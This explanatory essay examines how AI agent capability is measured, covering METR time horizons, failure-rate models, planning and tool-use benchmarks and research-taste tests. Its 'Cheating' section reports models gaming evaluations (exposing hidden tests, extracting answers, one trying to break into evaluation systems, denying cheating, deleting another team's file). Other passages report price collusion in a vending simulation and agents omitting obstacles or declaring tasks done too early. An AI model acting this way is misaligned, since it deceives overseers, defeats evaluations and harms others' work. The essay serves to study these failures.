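METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, which they fitted to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, and outside that range the curve was close to METR's line. Improving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

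One possible reason for the flat stretch is that a person needs time to read the instructions even when the task is easy, while an agent reads them in seconds. METR's researchers watched recordings of people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes and found that, in many cases, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time.

The new curve mainly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It makes little difference for the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows how difficulty relates to task length beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, horizons will rise sharply in that range without much change in the models.

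### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal progress

An agent with a ten-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as one with a five-hour horizon, but it is not necessarily twice as capable. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A student who gets six out of ten questions right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four, and the same is true of AI benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, bases its intervals on an assumption about the shape of the curve relating ability to scores.

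Capability isn't proportional to a model's time horizon, even though time has real units and a true zero. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single version upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined.

The times people take on tasks tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. A moderately harder problem can take ten times as long, and a more able person may finish in a fixed fraction of the time a less able person needs. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, an exponential rise in the horizon corresponds to a steady rise in ability.

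Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this reading. Their statistical model gives each AI system an ability score that is not expressed in minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model do. So METR's chart may measure ability on this suite well even where the human times on it are inaccurate.

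This objection does not undermine the claim that task length has grown exponentially, because task length is measured in human time. That growth also has some practical meaning, since employers pay for time. But the chart does not show that AI capability is growing exponentially.

Claims of acceleration are harder to defend. METR's line bends upward in 2024, when doublings started to come faster. This means that AI progress itself sped up only if every doubling is an equally large step, and the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that this isn't quite true.

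The way METR built the suite could also produce a bend. The suite combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones, and the apparent speed-up began around when models had mastered the short ones. Longer tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time, but raising its per-step accuracy to 99% raises that to about 90%. Steady improvement on individual steps would then look like faster improvement once the long tasks dominate the measurement.

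Epoch's index also starts rising faster in 2024, but this is limited corroboration because benchmark designers moved toward mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the same time, and the new models were strongest in those areas. Kwa and colleagues checked the original trend without the short tasks and found that growth from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019. This is good evidence that combining the short tasks with longer ones did not create the long-run trend, but it doesn't show how much of the later speed-up is real.

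### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and the environment mostly doesn't change unless the agent changes it. They used 16 factors based on these and similar differences to give a messiness score to each task that takes a person at least a minute.

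In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result because those tasks are the most realistic. That figure comes from older models, the best of which had horizons of under two hours. Messiness clearly lowered performance, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others.

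Automatic scoring can pass work that a person would reject. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the whole piece of work is fit to use, which for software includes whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR researchers found in a follow-up study that software maintainers would turn down about half of the SWE-bench repairs that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent could never reach 50% success, and its holistic 50% horizon would be zero. Maintainers reject some human work too, so a fair comparison would set the standard at the human acceptance rate, but a published horizon still depends heavily on how the work is scored.

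Witkin's sharpest criticism is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so most could expect to make more money by working slowly. The recruits also lacked context, and on issues from METR's own code, its engineers finished 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired.

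Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, lists many of the measure's limits in a note for METR (2026). Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, but points to choices that shortened the recorded times. Counting failed attempts would have lengthened them, since a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have added about 25%. These changes would not offset a factor of five. Whether that factor is an error depends on whom the agent is being compared with. An agent usually starts without knowing the project, so a newcomer is a fair comparison. For a company that wants to replace the engineer who wrote the code, that engineer's time is the better comparison.

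AI companies may also have trained their models on tasks like METR's. During 2025, the leading models' horizons passed through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which the companies were already working hard on. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

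Witkin estimates that about a third of the task families from HCAST, the largest part of the suite, had public solutions. Barry tested how much this mattered in the January 2026 suite, about 15% of which is public. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five RE-Bench research problems. Leaked answers are probably not the reason, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization problem in general.

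Kwa concedes that to avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would need gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones the companies train on, and that such tasks are hard to write.

### Other kinds of work

METR applied its method to other fields in 2025. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. As an extreme case, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

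A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings. If horizons for computer use grew as fast as those for software, they would trail by roughly two to four years, depending on whether the doubling time is 131 or 207 days. The gap may have narrowed somewhat since 2025, but an employer can still infer little from an agent's software horizon about how well the agent will do work that requires clicking through a visual interface.

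In some fields the measure does not work. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time was a poor predictor of AI success when METR tested video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labor market. When success hardly depends on human time, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a small improvement can move the point where it crosses 50% from minutes to weeks. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly follow the hours of work involved. Kwa writes that the reason is still unknown.

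Defenders of the trend point out that benchmarks in other fields also show exponential growth. In a reply to readers of Transformer, which published the essay, Witkin answers that those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. He says that many rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, that their tasks are just as artificial, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a fair reason to treat the agreement between benchmarks as less than fully independent evidence. But shared weaknesses don't explain why computer use comes out so far behind mathematics, so the benchmarks do pick up some real differences between fields.

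### Cheating

The way evaluators handle reward hacking can matter more than any of the statistical choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model run with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

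| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

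All three treatments assume that evaluators can detect the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute looked for it in its cybersecurity tests. A language model read the complete record of each run and marked actions that were out of scope or against the rules, and researchers checked its accuracy against examples they had identified by hand. Every model they tested tried to cheat some of the time. In one test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems.

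Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. NIST, the US standards agency, also had people confirm the cases of successful cheating that its software found in agent benchmarks, and cautions that the software may have missed others.

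The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more. Results from the security startup Gray Swan also show large differences between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these rates:

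| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but sampling error can't explain a spread this large. A benchmark that doesn't check for cheating could give the models at the bottom of the table a large undeserved advantage.

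Evaluators cannot simply use these rates to correct time horizons, because the tasks are different and Gray Swan counts more than faked scores. In one of its scenarios, for example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Low rates are also hard to interpret, and METR wrote in June that if later models showed far less misbehavior, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, only five months after METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. The change may partly reflect differences in what the two tests measure, and the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the newer model is more honest or harder to catch.

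### Which conclusions survive

The ranking of models is reliable when the gaps are large. Most errors push all the horizons in the same direction, and Opus 4.6 still ranks above Opus 4.5 even if its horizon is cut by 40%. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. A model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did can't be ranked with any confidence.

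The long-run trend is also robust. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times hardly affect the doubling time. Witkin objects that the errors may grow with task length, since an expert might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. The effect of such errors on the doubling time depends on the range of task lengths. Suppose that METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but overstated the longest by a factor of five. The measured time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). The correction would remove 2.3 of those doublings, raising the doubling time from 207 days to about 260.

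The same error would distort the recent estimates much more, because they cover a shorter range. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes takes only 6.5 doublings. Removing 2.3 of those would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 200 and eliminate most of the apparent acceleration. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has raised the same concern. The faster rate may well be real, but it is less certain than the growth itself.

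The past trend also provides little evidence about which growth curve will follow. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. They fit about equally well and produced similar curves for the past, but very different forecasts.

The absolute level is much less reliable. A horizon of 12 hours could be six or 24 with different tasks, and far less if the agent is compared with an engineer who knows the code or if a maintainer has to accept its work. But *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a deliberately absurd title, argues that METR's method understates progress toward human level because it demands the same reliability at every task length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and about half of the attempts by METR's own contractors failed. An agent could therefore match people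 on month-long projects well before it succeeded on half of them.

The claim that task-length results transfer to other work has the least support. Kwa warns that an employer can't delegate every task shorter than an agent's horizon, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. METR's tasks are self-contained and don't involve several rounds of discussion with a person, whereas most months-long projects require collaboration. A three-year horizon could therefore describe an agent that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that can do the whole job alone.

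## Long-horizon planning and tool use

A time horizon shows the length of tasks an agent can finish, but not which skills it needs to finish them. Planning and tool use are the obvious candidates. Planning means breaking a goal into steps, putting them in an order that works, keeping track of what is done and revising the remaining steps after a failure. Tool use means finding software that can do a step, choosing between the options, operating it correctly and reading what it returns.

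Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new billing system. Good planning includes backing up the records before deleting anything, remembering which ones have already moved, and changing the approach when the new system rejects foreign addresses. Good tool use includes finding the export function, giving it the right file format, and noticing that the exported file has 900 records when the shop has 1,000 customers.

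An agent can have access to tools without using them well, and it can run for a long time without planning. Connecting a model to a thousand tools gives it more ways to fail as well as more ways to succeed. An agent that retries the same broken command all night runs much longer than one that finds a different method that works in ten minutes.

### A constant chance of failure

Long tasks may not need a separate planning skill at all. Perhaps they are hard only because they have more steps, each with some chance of going wrong. If so, an agent that makes fewer errors per step will handle longer tasks automatically. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave this idea its simplest mathematical form. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person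 would take:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. This is a constant-hazard model, meaning that the failure rate is the same at each moment, and the same formula describes radioactive decay.

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours has a 25% chance of completing a 20-hour task, because doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The horizon for any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 9 minutes.

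Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row. The model explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same pace in METR's original data. If the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in the same period.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, whereas the curve predicts about a third. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

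The constant-hazard model fit people less well. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours. Their actual success rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people notice and repair their mistakes. The simplest version of the model excludes this by treating a task as a chain of subtasks in which one failure ends the attempt. But Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if nobody repaired anything.

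In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the hazard changes:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant-hazard model, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, most near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. Newer AI models had lower hazards overall but about the same k as older ones.

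The table compares the predictions for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.7.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are nearly identical for long tasks, but they differ when the required success rate is very high. This agent's 99% horizon is about 6 minutes on the logistic curve and about half a minute on the Weibull curve. METR's data don't clearly favor either curve, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

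### Why the curve can't settle the question

Differences between tasks can make an agent's overall hazard fall even if the agent doesn't recover from errors or become safer as it carries out a good plan. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but the agent's half-life is 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall success rate is 42% on 10-hour tasks and 35% on 20-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the rate would instead fall from 42% to 18%. The actual decline is smaller because nearly all the successes at 10 hours come from tasks with the 40-hour half-life.

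*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that any logistic or Weibull curve that seems to show a falling hazard is also compatible with a hazard that stays constant or rises within every task.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information, since they show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. When Zhao added this information to METR's data from the January 2026 suite, the hazard seemed to rise within tasks for nine of the ten strongest models, which could mean that errors pile up. But the result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

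Zhao tested that kind of assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all of the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 48-step and 96-step tasks was 31.5 percentage points. Most of the effect for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

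So lengthening a task can make each step harder as well as adding steps. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, with the correct starting value, and its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. This suggests that dividing a long task can help even when the model already knows every step. However, arithmetic chains are very different from agent work, and both models are much weaker than the best ones.

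### Carrying out a plan that is already known

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution, meaning carrying out the steps of an existing plan, separately from planning. Their task requires no planning or prior knowledge. The model is given a dictionary that assigns a number to each of several five-letter words. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

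Most of the models got the first step right almost every time but failed on longer sequences. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

If every step succeeds with probability p and no mistake can be repaired, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is

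H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. On a benchmark of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher, but it can do tasks ten times as long. This supports the view that much of the growth in time horizons could come from fewer errors per step.

Actual accuracy per step did not stay constant, however. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models performed well with a long, error-free record, but self-conditioning still affected them.

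Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. With a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are all from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of the current limit.

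An ordinary agent with a tool for running code could do this task more easily by writing a few lines that look up and add the numbers, instead of doing thousands of additions itself. Choosing to do that takes planning and tool use. Fewer errors per step and better planning are therefore partly interchangeable, because a good plan can replace many error-prone steps with one reliable one.

### Swapping a weaker model into one part of the loop

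Weakening the skills one at a time is a more direct way to compare them. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, split each turn of an agent's loop into three decisions. The planning model decides whether to search for more tools, use a tool or finish. The selection model picks a tool from those already found, and the execution model fills in the details of the call, such as a customer's name or a date. In the baseline, Claude Opus 5.5 made all three decisions. Cao and Liu then replaced it for one decision at a time with either the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

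They ran each combination once on 600 tasks in simulated business software, covering sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. A program checked the final state of the software.

| Decision given to a weaker model | Success with Haiku 5.5 | Success with Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 5.5 throughout) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
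| Execution | 23% | 30% |

The paper's table gives the results above, but its text reports a fall from 29% to 15% when Haiku does the planning. Giving the planning to a weaker model causes the largest drop in both. The one-point loss when Sonnet selects the tools could easily be chance, but the three decisions rank in the same order for both weaker models.

These results show that deciding what to do next matters a great deal, but "planning" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The planning model never has to write out a plan. Because it controls when the agent stops, a weak planner can ruin a run just by ending it early. The size of the drop also depends on how much worse Haiku is than Opus at each skill. If Haiku is nearly as good as Opus at choosing tools, the experiment will make tool selection look unimportant.

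Cao and Liu also gave ordinary single-model agents a description of the usual workflows in each field and a library of the relevant tools. Opus's success rate rose to 55%, and Haiku's rose to 38%, higher than Opus's rate without help. Part of the gain must come from not having to search for tools, but the result suggests that much of what looks like poor planning is unfamiliarity with how a job is normally done, which an employer can fix with a page of instructions.

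### When tools fail

The business software in PSE worked as described. Real tools break, return outdated information or do something slightly different from what their name suggests. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with these problems, using 327 shopping-related tasks built around 1,665 tools. An agent can't see the full list of tools and has to search it, and one tool often needs another's output as its input. Even the most direct solution takes at least five different tool calls, and a typical task takes about 25 turns.

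Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9% when the tools worked normally, apart from some decoys with warnings in their descriptions. Liu and colleagues then blocked tools on possible solution paths, always leaving at least one way to finish. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to about 30% when one path remained and to 11.4% when only the longest path remained.

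Silent failures, in which a tool returns a meaningless value instead of an error message, did the most damage. Agents can respond to an error message by looking elsewhere, but they often passed meaningless values, such as a refund status of "tuna", on to the next tool. The definition of tool use should therefore include reading results, because an agent can call the right tool correctly and still fail by accepting a meaningless answer.

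In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful tool call and never progressed again. Across the failed runs of all the models that Liu and colleagues analyzed, in 78% of unhelpful calls the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to use the tool they had found most recently instead of better ones they had found earlier.

Agents got back on track before failing in only 3% of failed runs. This figure excludes runs in which the agent recovered and finished the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover. In a more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring, up to five times, whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the instruction was in effect a hint that the answer was wrong.

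The stronger agents were also more likely to search backward from the goal, looking for tools that could produce the information they needed, while the weaker ones mostly searched forward, looking for tools that could use the information they had. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved none of the tasks, made over 16 forward searches for every backward one. With only ten models, this correlation can't show that backward search causes success, but a simple difference in errors per step doesn't easily explain it.

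Five of the ten models in the study came out in 2024 or 2025 and the other five earlier in 2026, so the newest models may do much better. The results still suggest that long tasks require more than accurate steps. Revising a plan after a failure seems to be a separate skill, which the constant-hazard model leaves out.

### Planning and memory in the scaffold

Part of this skill can come from the software around the model. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold that divides a request into up to six subtasks, keeps a record of progress, and checks and repairs the final product. It was tested with the model GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and then producing slides, and another language model scored the results. The score was 0.771 out of 1 without the division into subtasks or the final check, 0.804 with either one alone, and 0.821 with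 both. The average time per task rose from 28 minutes to 54.

These are small gains on a small benchmark, and the simplest version did better than the full one on 12 tasks. A capable model apparently does most of its planning without a scaffold that lays out the steps. But the researchers had to keep the memory system on in every version, because without it the agent lost track of its work or filled its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

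Agents usually summarize their earlier work when the context window fills up, which can lose details such as why a particular fix failed. OpenAI introduced a different method in its coding agent, Codex, when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress the same history repeatedly.

Keeping track of things matters even more in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. A run covers many millions of tokens, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

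Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that the top models earn only a small fraction of that. In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival simulated vending machines and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

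That is 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is unfair to the models because competition lowers prices. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, rather than a person's actual result in the game. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since August.

Unlike a time horizon, the simulation measures whether an agent can make consistently good decisions and keep to a strategy over months of simulated time. Most of the decisions are easy, and the agent can recover from most mistakes. If it orders too many drinks in March, it can order fewer in April. The constant-hazard model doesn't apply, because it assumes that a single failure ends the task.

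### Operating a computer

Basic tool use no longer separates the strongest models on short tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests computer use with 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the best system at 90.2% in August and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. gentic.news reports 83.4% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.4% for people. Agents passed the human score on this test about a year after METR found that they had far shorter time horizons for visual computer use than for software.

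Models still differ widely on longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 includes jobs such as filing an expense claim or completing a visa form. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. For somewhat older models, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 at 20.3%. Some of that gap may come from the software, since GPT-5.5 used a tool that batches actions and Opus 4.7 did not.

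The headline scores on OSWorld 2.0 give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page reports that the best full-completion rate in July was only about 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 83.4% of the tasks on the older test. If each OSWorld 2.0 task were a series of older tasks with independent chances of failure, it would take about nine of them to produce that drop. Nine is plausible, so the gap doesn't prove that the longer tasks need a different skill. It does show that short-task scores and partial credit are poor guides for someone who needs a whole task finished, such as filling in a visa form.

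PlanBench-XL supports the same conclusion. Across all ten models, success correlated more strongly with how much useful information an agent discovered (0.90) than with how seldom it made an invalid tool call (0.44). Basic errors can still make an agent fail. GPT-5.4-Mini made invalid calls 51.7% of the time and solved only 3.1% of the tasks. But such errors matter less among stronger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of invalid calls was less than half of GPT-5.4's (2.9% compared with 6.3%), yet the two solved almost the same share of tasks.

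### Obstacles that agents don't mention

Sometimes an agent can't reach its goal, for example because a file is missing or the agent doesn't have permission to open it. An employee would normally report the problem, and an agent that does the same has handled it well even though the task remains unfinished. If it instead leaves out the affected part without saying so, or substitutes a guess, the work is less useful than if it had reported the problem.

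OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, so the omissions are at least partly a matter of habit rather than ability.

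Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops or declare a task complete too soon, despite impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. A few testers' impressions are weak evidence of how often this happens. But loops and early stopping are both planning failures, and a benchmark that records only pass or fail can't distinguish them from a wrong answer.

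People can also delegate less work when agents don't report the obstacles they hit. A person who can't trust an agent's report of what it finished has to check everything, which could take many hours for a 40-hour task. The problem grows when agents work in teams, because one agent's report becomes another agent's input. A report that doesn't mention a missing file is the same kind of silent failure that did the most damage in PlanBench-XL.

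## Research taste and judgment without fast feedback

An agent that plans well and uses its tools correctly can still spend a week on a question that wasn't worth asking. Research taste is the ability to pick questions, experiments and interpretations that turn out to be worth the effort. It covers several skills that evaluators can test separately. Suppose a team notices that a language model gives worse medical advice to users who sound upset. The team then needs taste for at least four things:

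- choosing a problem, or deciding whether this one matters more than the other oddities the team noticed that month;
- predicting results, or guessing which of several possible fixes will work before paying to try them;
- judging work, or telling whether another group's paper on the same effect supports its conclusions;
- stopping, or deciding after three weeks of weak results whether to continue.

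People can be good at some of these skills and bad at others. A careful reviewer may have few ideas, and a researcher with many good ideas may hold on to the bad ones for years.

### Why taste is hard to train and test

Reinforcement learning needs many graded attempts, and research provides few. A model can attempt the same programming problem thousands of times in a day, but a research project may take months and produce one outcome, which can depend on luck as much as on the choice of project. Even a success doesn't show that the team chose well, because nobody finds out how the rejected projects would have turned out.

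Without known answers, evaluators have to use a substitute. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post that introduces a test called TastyBench, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The test estimates this rate by fitting a straight line to the paper's cumulative citation counts. The post defends citation velocity as a decent measure of how much a paper sped up its field, and one that needs no experts. But researchers also cite papers because the topic is fashionable or the authors are well known, so a model could do well by predicting popularity.

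Another problem with tests based on published papers is that the model may have read the paper during training. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests checking for this by giving the model only the title and the list of authors and asking for every detail it can recall. A model whose training ended before the paper appeared provides a baseline, since it can only guess.

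New proposals avoid the memory problem, but then the only available answer key is the opinion of experts, and experts often disagree.

### Choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have prompted these proposals. Baig and colleagues filtered the questions and added some of their own, which left them with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in response to those questions.

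Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs, and could change their scores after discussion. They also recorded their confidence.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

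The recorded discussions show why experts disagree. In 23% of cases, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could resolve a disagreement about whether a technique generalizes, but not one about how much novelty should count.

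Even a perfect judge wouldn't match every label. If two researchers each identify the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Under these assumptions, 77% agreement implies that a is about 0.87, so a judge who was always right would match about 87% of the labels.

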